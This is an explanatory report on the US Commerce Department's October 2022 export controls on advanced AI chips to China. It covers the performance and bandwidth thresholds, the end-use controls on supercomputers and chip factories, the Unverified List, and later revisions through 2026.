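# The October 7, 2022 US rule on advanced computing chips: what it controlled and how

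## What BIS issued on October 7, 2022, and what a license requirement meant

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, released two rules on China. The longer rule required a license to send China the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the computers that contain them. It also restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers and to factories in China that make advanced chips. The shorter rule revised a list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS had been unable to confirm. Neither rule was formally a ban. Exporters could still apply for a license, so the effect of the chip controls depended a good deal on which exceptions remained and how BIS meant to judge applications.

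### How the export regulations work

Both rules amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first has to know whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled US content (25 percent by value for most destinations), and certain products that foreign factories make with US technology. Many of these items can be exported without a license, because an exporter needs one only if some other provision requires it.

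Whether an item needs a license usually depends on its classification. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the type of item. So 3A090, the ECCN BIS created for the chips, belongs to category 3 (electronics) and group A (equipment, assemblies and components), while 4A090 covers computers and assemblies containing those chips. Each entry has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks up each reason and the destination in a table called the Country Chart, and needs a license if the cell has an X and no exception applies. For some entries, including the one for the chips, the exporter instead uses a provision that names the countries directly.

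An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for, and an end-user control depends on who will use it. Both apply in addition to controls based on the item's classification. For example, a US company can ordinarily sell a processor in ECCN 3A991 to a Chinese buyer without a license, because BIS controls items in that category for anti-terrorism reasons only. Under the October rule, the company needed a license if it had "knowledge" (which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability) that the processor was going into a Chinese supercomputer. Even before October, it would have needed one if the buyer was on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, and the buyer's entry covered the processor.

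### Two documents with one date

BIS issued the longer document, usually called "the October 7 rule", as an interim final rule (BIS, 2022). Its citation, 87 FR 62186, gives its volume and page in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An interim final rule binds exporters while the agency is still collecting comments on it. BIS took comments until December 12, 2022, and later extended the deadline to January 31, 2023. It did not have to seek comments before issuing the rule, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the normal notice-and-comment requirement.

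The other document, BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), 87 FR 61971, was issued as a final rule and contains no chip thresholds. BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine. It also clarified that it could add a company to the Entity List because of a government's sustained failure to cooperate with its checks.

The two rules are easy to confuse. BIS announced them in one press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and published both in the Federal Register on October 13. The interim final rule also lists 28 Chinese organizations, but these were already on the Entity List and BIS was widening the controls on them. None of them is among the 31 in the other rule.

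### BIS's reasons, and the letters of August 2022

BIS justified the chip controls mainly by citing China's military modernization. In the preamble to the interim final rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited China's use of advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and its use of AI to surveil citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

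The preamble's most specific evidence concerns supercomputers. BIS repeated its 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology had used US-origin processors and boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS believed had a role in nuclear explosive work. For military AI, BIS listed uses but named no comparable system. It explained that, at least for chipmaking, it would not wait for proof of a military customer because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and defense industry, makes it hard for suppliers to tell which items are for restricted uses. The same reasoning fits the chip control, which applied regardless of how the Chinese buyer planned to use the chips.

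In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Thea Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary for export administration, described a broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories. Citing National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, she told exporters that the United States should stop settling for a relative advantage in advanced logic and memory chips and instead keep "as large of a lead as possible".

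Two chip companies faced similar controls before the October rule. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia, the largest producer of graphics processors, that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The requirement also covered systems containing those chips and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate, according to a longer extract in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) relayed Reuters reporting that Nvidia's competitor AMD faced new restrictions on its MI250 chip. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to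 $400 million in sales.

Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) traced the power to section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license because of the risk of military use in China, Russia and a few other countries, and noted that BIS rarely used it. A letter binds only the company that receives it. A questioner pointed out to Kendler that the manufacturers who build these chips into computers had received none. Kendler would not comment on whether specific letters existed, though BIS had referred to "company-specific restrictions" on AI chips in its October 7 press release. The interim final rule applied the requirement to every exporter and kept the pairing of processing performance with chip-to-chip data rate.

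### Three starting dates

The controls did not all begin on October 7. BIS staggered them over two weeks, and the chip controls came last.

| Date in 2022 | What took effect |
|---|---|
| October 7 | License requirement for certain chipmaking equipment (ECCN 3B090); controls on supplies to advanced chip factories in China and to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment; the separate Unverified List rule |
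| October 12 | Limits on US persons' support for advanced chip production in China |
| October 21 | ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 for chips and computers; the supercomputer end-use control; the new rules on foreign-made items, including those for the 28 Entity List organizations; the temporary general license |

Nvidia and AMD gained little from the delay because their letters already applied, but it mattered more to computer makers. Kendler told them that October 21 was the last day to ship 4A090 computers to China without a license, even though the new code took effect that same day. Under a separate grace provision, goods already on the dock or on their way to a port on October 7 could continue without a license if the exporter shipped them before November 7.

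### What the requirement meant for a chip

From October 21, anyone who wanted to export a 3A090 chip to China, reexport it there from a third country, or transfer it between parties inside China needed a BIS license. The related software and technology needed a license too. The stated reason for control was "regional stability", which eCFR's *Regional stability*, the current online text of the provision, explains as supporting US foreign policy to maintain regional stability. BIS imposed the control unilaterally and wrote that multilateral controls would replace it if an international export control regime adopted them. BIS also controlled the chips for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea required a license.

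The rule's controls on China covered Hong Kong but, at first, not Macau. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explained that the agency treated Macau as a separate destination, and only advised exporters to watch for warning signs when shipping there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the same controls to Macau, effective January 17, 2023, citing China's heavy investment in a semiconductor zone there and the risk that goods would move on to the mainland. Macau kept its separate status in the EAR for other purposes.

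The regional stability control did not apply to "deemed exports". Under export law, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. A US chip designer therefore did not need a license under the new control to let a Chinese engineer in its California office work with 3A090 technology. The anti-terrorism control had no such exemption, so BIS still required a license for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. Those nationals could keep using technology they had lawfully received before the new codes took effect.

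Exporters can often avoid applying for a license by using a license exception, a standing permission for a type of transaction. For the new chips and computers BIS left three:

- RPL, for servicing and replacement parts
- GOV, here only for shipments by or to US government agencies
- TSU, for certain technology and software, including updates

BIS limited license exceptions RPL and TSU to support for equipment that had reached its location lawfully and was still in legal use. A Chinese data center that had bought A100s in 2021 could therefore get them repaired and update their software, but it could not use these exceptions to buy more. If the machine was a supercomputer under the rule's definition, even repairs needed a license, because no license exception applied to the end-use control. Licenses that BIS had already granted stayed valid until they expired, unless BIS acted against a particular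 one.

Because companies send chips to China for assembly and testing and then sell them elsewhere, BIS created a temporary general license, in force from October 21, 2022, through April 7, 2023. Companies could use it if they were headquartered outside three EAR country groups (D:1, D:5 and E), which include China and other places subject to US arms embargoes. It covered integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. It did not cover delivery to an end user in China, or dealings with Entity List organizations that separately required a license. Kendler confirmed that an eligible company could send chips to parties in China for these steps so long as the chips were not ultimately destined for a party there. Before shipping, the company had to record the recipient's name, full address and headquarters location.

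BIS expected the whole rule to bring in 1,700 more license applications a year and attributed 1,600 of them to the advanced computing items. It also expected 50 for chipmaking equipment, 25 for supplies to chip factories, five for supercomputers and five for the activities of US persons. These estimates do not cover how many licenses BIS would grant.

### How BIS meant to judge the applications

BIS would deny most license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses a license unless the applicant shows reason to grant it. The law firm Fenwick later described denial under this policy as almost certain.

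BIS made an exception to the presumption of denial but gave inconsistent accounts of its scope. In section 742.6(b)(10) of the regulation, BIS promised case-by-case review for "semiconductor manufacturing items" going to end users in China headquartered in the United States or in two groups of mostly allied countries. Reviewers would consider the level of technology, the customers and the applicant's compliance plans. Finished AI chips do not appear to be manufacturing items, so a US cloud company that wanted 3A090 chips for its own data center in Shanghai faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

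Kendler described a more generous policy than the one in the rule. She said that for "all the controls published on Friday", BIS would review applications for the facilities of US and allied companies case by case and presume denial for all others. Under that policy, the Shanghai data center would get case-by-case review. She also said BIS would review applications case by case once the temporary general license expired, but the rule referred those applicants back to section 742.6(b)(10), which meant a presumption of denial for chips.

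In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote as if the exception for US and allied companies also covered the supercomputer control, but the regulatory text limits the exception in that section to advanced chip factories. A briefing cannot amend a regulation, so the narrow reading is the better one for AI chips. Still, Kendler ran the side of BIS responsible for licensing, so a US company with its own site in China had some reason to apply for a license.

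BIS has since changed both the controls and the review policy. On October 17, 2023, it issued two rules that updated and expanded the controls from November 17, according to Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). By January 2026, the regional stability license requirement for the top tier of chips applied worldwide, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

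The presumption of denial lasted longer, but it too ended for some chips. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a 25 percent payment to the United States. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip had to be exported from the United States, with a "total processing performance" (BIS's later measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualified. Exporters still needed a license, and BIS (2026) required applicants to list remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies had headquarters there.

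## The chip test: 4800 TOPS-bit and 600 gigabytes per second

Under ECCN 3A090.a, BIS controlled chips that met two thresholds. A chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Its computing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to be 4800 or more. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, summarized this as 300 TOPS at 16 bits with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. When an exporter asked what BIS meant by AI, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

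Pairing the two thresholds had a technical justification. Developers train a large AI model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging partial results, so slow links leave fast chips idle. The pairing also spared gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card exceeds the computing threshold, at about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but it exchanges data with the rest of the machine at only about 64 gigabytes per second.

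### How to count to 4800

A chip that works with numbers half as long can usually process about twice as many per second. A plain TOPS threshold would therefore have rated the same chip twice as powerful in its 8-bit mode as in its 16-bit mode. Multiplying by bit length cancels the difference, as in the two examples that BIS put in the rule:

600 TOPS × 8 bits = 300 TOPS × 16 bits = 4800

The entry had four paragraphs for different kinds of circuit:

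- a.1 covered digital processors that execute machine instructions, such as graphics processors.
- a.2 covered other digital units, such as artificial neurons built directly into the hardware. It left out any unit already counted under a.1.
- a.3 covered analog and multi-level units, which have no obvious bit length. BIS assigned them 8 bits, so they reached the threshold at 600 TOPS.
- a.4 covered combinations. A chip with 150 TOPS at 16 bits in its digital processors and 300 TOPS in analog units scored 2400 for each, and so 4800 in total.

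BIS also defined an "operation" for the units in a.2 and a.3. It counted 2N−1 operations each time a unit updated its output from N inputs, and it counted adjustable weights as inputs. Read literally, this formula overcounts the arithmetic. A neuron that multiplies four signals by four weights and adds the results does four multiplications and three additions, but it has eight inputs, so the formula gives 15 operations instead of seven.

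BIS told exporters to use the theoretical maximum, with every processing element running at once, and the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. If a chip had several modes, the one with the highest TOPS-bit value counted. But exporters had to use performance on "dense" data, even though manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros in "sparse" data.

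The transfer rate covered all of a chip's inputs and outputs except its connections to volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents without power. BIS also counted any rate a chip was "programmable to have", so a manufacturer could not avoid the control with a software limit that a customer could remove.

### Five chips under the test

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense data. That gives 312 × 16 = 4992, just over the threshold of 4800. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same result. The sheet also lists 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, and another 64 for PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer. The A100 therefore met both thresholds and needed a license.

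In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing performance as the A100, but Nvidia had cut NVLink to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023 as the equivalent version of the newer H100.

| Chip | Operations per second | TOPS-bit value | Transfer rate, GB/s | Met 3A090.a in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4992 | 600 + 64 | Yes |
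| Nvidia A800 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4992 | 400 + 64 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | about 989 trillion at 16 bits | about 15,800 | 900 + 128 | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | about 989 trillion at 16 bits | about 15,800 | 400 + 128 | No |
| AMD EPYC 9654 | about 5.4 trillion at 64 bits | about 350 | about 1,000 | No |

The EPYC 9654, a general-purpose server processor, has 128 PCIe lanes and easily exceeds the bandwidth threshold, but its computing performance is far below 4800. The H800 is more troubling because it had more than three times the threshold's computing performance, yet its slower links allowed Nvidia to sell it in China without a license under 3A090.

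### Two problems in the drafting

BIS defined bit length as the "highest bit length of any input or output of that operation". AI chips usually multiply short numbers and add the products to a longer running total, which limits rounding errors. The A100, for example, can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total at 32 bits. BIS's example, 300 trillion floating-point operations at 16 bits, suggests that such a chip should use 16. But the output has 32 bits, and on that reading the A100 scores 9984. In 8-bit mode, where the total is also 32 bits long, it scores 19,968. Multiplying the number of operations per second by bit length was meant to make the modes comparable, but on this reading it does not.

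The A100 is over the threshold under either way of counting operations. A chip with fast links and 200 TOPS at 16 bits would score either 3200 or 6400, so the counting method determined whether it needed a license. Companies complained to BIS that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry didn't use the term consistently, and in October 2023 BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Another commenter asked whether the listed "bit-manipulation" operations covered any data processing, including that done by a network switch. BIS answered that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

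The other problem was a mismatch between two entries. A chip fell under 3A090 at 4800 "or more" and 600 "or more", but ECCN 4A090 covered computers containing a chip that "exceeds the limit in 3A090.a". Read literally, the rule required a license for a chip exactly at the limit on its own but not inside a server. The difference could matter for the A100, whose NVLink rate is exactly 600 and which exceeds that figure only if its PCIe connection is counted. But BIS made its intention clear enough when Kendler told exporters that 4A090 applied to a computer containing a chip controlled by 3A090, and a company that relied on the word "exceeds" would have taken a considerable risk.

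### Computers, software and chips with other codes

A single controlled chip brought a whole computer, circuit assembly or component under 4A090. A commenter objected that this was too broad for civilian products that happened to include such a chip. BIS replied that buyers could otherwise get around the chip control by ordering the chips already installed. It did narrow the entry by explaining that 4A090 covered general-purpose computers, not specialized appliances such as DNA sequencers.

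Separate codes covered software and technology for the chips and computers. For the chips, 3D001 covered software specially designed for their development or production, and 3E001 covered the corresponding technology. For the computers, the codes were 4D090 and 4E001. In 2023, BIS corrected two mistakes in 4E001. The entry had controlled technology for using a 4A090 computer, although 3E001 did not control technology for using the chip inside it. 4E001 had also carried a national security control that, as a commenter pointed out, required licenses for every country except Canada.

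Some chips and computers with encryption functions belong in Category 5 of the Commerce Control List, whatever their speed. BIS left them there instead of moving them to 3A090, but required a license for China for anything elsewhere on the list that met or exceeded 3A090's parameters. It also withdrew the license exception that exporters normally use for encryption products. Companies found the requirement hard to apply because some of the affected entries did not mention it. In 2023 BIS conceded that it had departed from its usual practice, and replaced the general wording with new paragraphs, all ending in ".z", in nine entries.

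### The lower tier: 3A991.p and 4A994.l

BIS also created a much lower tier. A chip not specified in another entry fell under 3A991.p if it reached either 8 TOPS, not multiplied by bit length, or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. The TOPS threshold was low even for consumer products. Apple advertised 15.8 trillion operations per second for the AI circuits in its 2021 iPhone processor. BIS put computers containing such chips in 4A994.l, where it again wrote "exceeds" although the limit was "or more".

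The A800 and H800 belonged in this tier, which did not by itself require a license for China. The tier mattered mainly because it gave BIS a code to use in other controls, including the one on chips for Chinese supercomputers.

### Did the bandwidth condition work?

Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test" for reduced export control and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. This reading of the rule seems sound, since the A800 was below one of the two thresholds BIS had published. BIS had also invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips, so it had not treated the thresholds as settled.

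The best evidence on whether slower links kept Chinese companies from training advanced models comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how its engineers trained the V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. It says that the cut in NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second was a real handicap, and explains how the engineers worked around it. During training, they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips and needs very fast links. V3 sends each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts, and the engineers limited the experts used for each piece to at most four servers. They also assigned up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to moving data.

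The engineers also fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network adapters to carry traffic between servers. Nvidia's cut had slowed only the traffic inside each server, so traffic between servers could be as fast as in an H100 cluster.

DeepSeek therefore spent engineering time working around the bandwidth condition, and some of its processor blocks did no arithmetic. It did not train the same model on H100s, so this account does not show how much the condition held it back. But the condition did not stop a capable team from training a competitive model. Limiting bandwidth alone was unlikely to do so, because it left computing performance unlimited.

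### What BIS put in its place

BIS dropped the transfer rate from 3A090 in its October 2023 rule. Its press release described a new density threshold as a way to preempt future workarounds. In the rule's preamble, however, BIS told a commenter who wanted the transfer rate explained that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", although the new thresholds do not contain it.

"Total processing performance" (TPP) replaced the TOPS-bit value. For ordinary chips the two values are nearly the same, and the A100 still scores 4992. BIS now counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as most data sheets do. It takes the bit length from the numbers being multiplied, so the length of the running total no longer matters. BIS worked on the definition with its technical advisory committee. It considered publishing a practical guide to the old calculation but decided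 to simplify the text.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.0. A manufacturer could cut that design into three chips of 1664 TPP each, and a buyer could install three times as many. Each would be far below 4800, but the density would still be about 6.0. BIS set the thresholds to catch this:

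| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips below 4800 TPP were exempt if their makers did not design or market them for data centers. For chips just below the top tier, exporters could first notify BIS rather than immediately apply for a license, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses. Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied this requirement to them on October 23, before the rest of the rule took effect.

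Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside every row of the table. Its fast memory and links made it useful for running already trained models. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This brought bandwidth back into the controls, now as a reason to require a license for a chip with modest computing performance.

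### Where 3A090 and the China policy stand now

As of December 2026, TPP and performance density still define the controlled processors. In December 2024, BIS added a third paragraph, 3A090.c, to cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have also had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption in November 2026.

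The license requirement has always covered China, but the other countries it covers have changed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the requirement worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the worldwide requirement on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restored the earlier requirement for three country groups, which include China, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips would be diverted from those five countries.

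A Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery abroad. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is located elsewhere.

BIS still decides applications under its January 2026 policy, and its summary of the November rule lists no change to that policy. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 for case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is so close to the limits that BIS probably set them with that chip in mind. BIS now uses memory bandwidth, which it left out of the 2022 test, as one of two numbers to determine how it reviews an application.

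BIS attached several conditions to this review. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to US customers for domestic use. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent US laboratory must check the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves, though it may test only a sample. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

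Everything else still faces a presumption of denial, including H200s to be sent to China from a third country and H200s for a Chinese company's data center abroad. So does Nvidia's B200, which exceeds both limits at about 36,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes per second.

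## Controls on end use, and the Unverified List

Under 3A090, a chip needed a license for China because of its specifications. BIS also added a section to the EAR, § 744.23, that required a license because of an item's intended use. It covered supplies for supercomputers in China, factories there that made advanced chips, and companies there that made chipmaking equipment. It applied when the exporter had "knowledge" of the use.

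### What counted as a supercomputer

BIS defined a supercomputer as a computing system that could in theory reach at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second on numbers with a decimal point. Physicists and engineers often need 64-bit numbers, for example to simulate explosions, while AI developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The definition therefore suited weapons laboratories better than AI data centers.

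The volume equals that of 400 racks, each 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, which would cover 6,400 square feet of floor. In a note to the definition, BIS wrote that the space "may include" gaps between racks and adjacent floors of a building. If the gaps count, an operator could in principle escape the definition by spacing the racks further apart, although longer cables would slow the machine.

In BIS's public briefing, Kendler described computers of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits as "exascale supercomputers". Exascale normally means 1,000 petaflops, ten times the rule's threshold. An exporter who relied on the usual meaning could have overlooked a 150-petaflop machine that the regulation covered. China had been running machines above the threshold for years. The Top500 ranking lists Sunway TaihuLight with a theoretical peak of about 125 petaflops and the upgraded Tianhe-2 with about 101.

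Exporters also asked how much they had to find out about a customer's machine. Kendler answered that the due diligence standard was the same as for any transaction. Kendler added that it would be "appropriate to seek guidance from BIS" if public information suggested that a party was working at the petaflop level but did not include the machine's floor space.

### How many A100s make a supercomputer?

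Nvidia rates the A100 at 9.7 teraflops at 64 bits, or 19.5 with its tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. There are 1,000 teraflops in a petaflop, so 100 petaflops takes this many chips, rounded up:

Without tensor cores: 100,000 ÷ 9.7 = 10,310

With tensor cores: 100,000 ÷ 19.5 = 5,129

BIS wrote "maximum theoretical compute capacity", so the tensor-core figure is probably right. An operator would need 642 servers with eight chips each. At four servers per rack, they would fill 161 racks, well under the 400 that fit in the volume BIS specified.

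The 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops is harder to apply because the A100 has two speeds that could count as 32-bit. At its ordinary 32-bit speed of 19.5 teraflops, reaching the threshold takes 10,257 chips. But its tensor cores also support TF32, which stores each number in 32 bits and uses only 19 of them when multiplying. In TF32 the A100 reaches 156 teraflops, so 1,283 chips would be enough. TF32 probably does not count, because BIS used the term "single-precision", which normally means the standard format that uses all 32 bits.

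This detail matters for the A800 and H800 because 3A090 did not cover them, and the supercomputer control was one of the few limits on how many a Chinese company could put in one machine. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3. At about 67 teraflops each, they total 137 petaflops at 32 bits. Nvidia had cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 teraflop, so the cluster was below both thresholds. In TF32 it would have reached about 1,000 petaflops. So on the more natural reading, a cluster that could train a competitive AI model did not count as a supercomputer.

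### Which supplies for a supercomputer needed a license

BIS listed the hardware by its classification:

- chips in ECCNs 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992
- computers, circuit assemblies and components in 4A003, 4A004, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992

The important code here is 3A991, because it includes ordinary processors far below the 3A090 thresholds. Software and technology are not on the list.

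The section's list of codes also omitted 3A090 and 4A090. Chips and computers with those codes already needed a license for China, but the omission created a small gap. Read literally, the section's bar on license exceptions did not apply to a replacement A100 for a Chinese supercomputer, although BIS's preamble suggests that it was meant to. The bar clearly applied to the listed codes, so an exporter could not use license exception RPL to send a replacement 3A001 chip for such a machine.

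The control covered developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing a supercomputer that was in China or on its way there. Any one of these activities was enough, and there was no minimum quantity, so a single spare processor could need a license. The control also covered hardware that a manufacturer would put into, or use to develop or produce, a component or other equipment for the supercomputer. It depended on where the supercomputer was, regardless of the owner's nationality, so it applied to an American company's supercomputer in Shanghai but not to a Chinese company's supercomputer in Malaysia.

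BIS could also tell a company directly that it needed a license for a particular customer because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to one of these uses. Only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration could give or direct such a notice, and BIS had to confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. A notice could cover any item subject to the EAR, including items outside the listed codes. A company that received no notice still had to comply with the general rule.

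### Chip factories and the equipment inside them

For chip factories, BIS used no list of codes. If an exporter knew that an item was for developing or producing chips at an advanced factory in China, it needed a license for anything subject to the EAR, down to basic tools and supplies. A factory was advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the processing, with non-planar transistors (whose channels rise above the silicon surface) or at a technology node of 16/14 nanometers or less
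- NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less (half the distance between repeating features)

The control covered the whole factory, so if it made both 14-nanometer and 28-nanometer chips, supplies for the 28-nanometer line also needed a license. But BIS treated each building on a company's campus as a separate facility, according to JD Supra's *Just the Facts*, a summary of the agency's October 2022 guidance. A manufacturer could therefore keep its older production outside the control by housing it in a separate building. Kendler added that the control did not cover later steps at other sites if they left the chip's technology level unchanged.

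Exporters often do not know what a Chinese factory makes. BIS dealt with this by requiring a license for a narrower set of items in cases of doubt:

| What the exporter knows about the factory | What needs a license under this control |
|---|---|
| It makes chips that meet one of the criteria | Everything subject to the EAR |
| It makes chips, but the exporter does not know whether they meet the criteria | Chipmaking and test equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 |
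| It makes only less advanced chips | Nothing |

An exporter could not simply accept the customer's description. Kendler gave the example of equipment specially designed for advanced production but supposedly going to a factory for older chips. If a distributor had no customer yet, BIS suggested that it state in writing that it understood the rule. The distributor would also promise either to report the final customer later or to apply for any necessary license itself.

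BIS also required a license for any item that would help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment or its parts in China. One of the equipment codes, 3B991, includes older machinery and even certain clean-room filters, so an American company that sold material to a Chinese maker of those filters could need a license. Kendler described the aim as restricting "indigenous" equipment production, which would otherwise give Chinese factories a way around the controls on foreign machines.

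### How BIS changed § 744.23

Commenters asked for more time before rules of this kind take effect. BIS replied in its October 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. The same rule extended the supercomputer and chip-factory controls, which already covered China and Macau, to all of Country Group D:5, which consists of China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A companion BIS rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls.

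The supercomputer control otherwise changed little. The February 2025 text, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, lists the same hardware codes and still allows no license exceptions. BIS changed the chip factory controls more. It wrote Kendler's point about later production steps into the regulation by excluding assembly, testing and packaging that do not alter a chip's technology level. It also added a control on software and technology for designing advanced chips that a factory in China or another D:5 country will produce.

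For chipmaking equipment, BIS narrowed the control to items on the Commerce Control List, which left out the most basic supplies. But it extended the control to companies headquartered in China that develop or produce such equipment in other countries.

BIS also relaxed its review policy for foreign companies. Applications for end users headquartered in the United States or allied countries now have a presumption of approval, unless a company from China or another D:5 country owns a majority of the end user. This policy applies to the whole section, so it also covers the supercomputers of US and allied companies, which were under a presumption of denial in the 2022 text. BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside the control does the same job, since a refusal would mostly shift the sale to a competitor.

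### What the Unverified List does

End-use controls depend on BIS being able to find out where goods go. US officials do this partly through end-use checks, before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. When BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, it may put the foreign party on the Unverified List.

The other rule of October 7, BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022), gives several reasons why BIS may be unable to verify a company. Officials may be unable to find the company at its stated address, the company may be unable to produce the goods or account for them, or its government may refuse to schedule the visit. None of these proves wrongdoing, and BIS explained that it may not have enough information to put such a company on the Entity List.

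A listing has three effects on exporters:

- They cannot use license exceptions for transactions involving the party.
- Where no license is necessary, they must first obtain a signed statement in which the party promises, among other things, to comply with the EAR and cooperate with end-use checks.
- They must file electronic export information for every export of physical goods involving the party.

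The listing does not itself create a license requirement. After October 7, an American company could still sell ordinary 3A991 processors to a listed Chinese university if it first obtained the signed statement and no other control applied.

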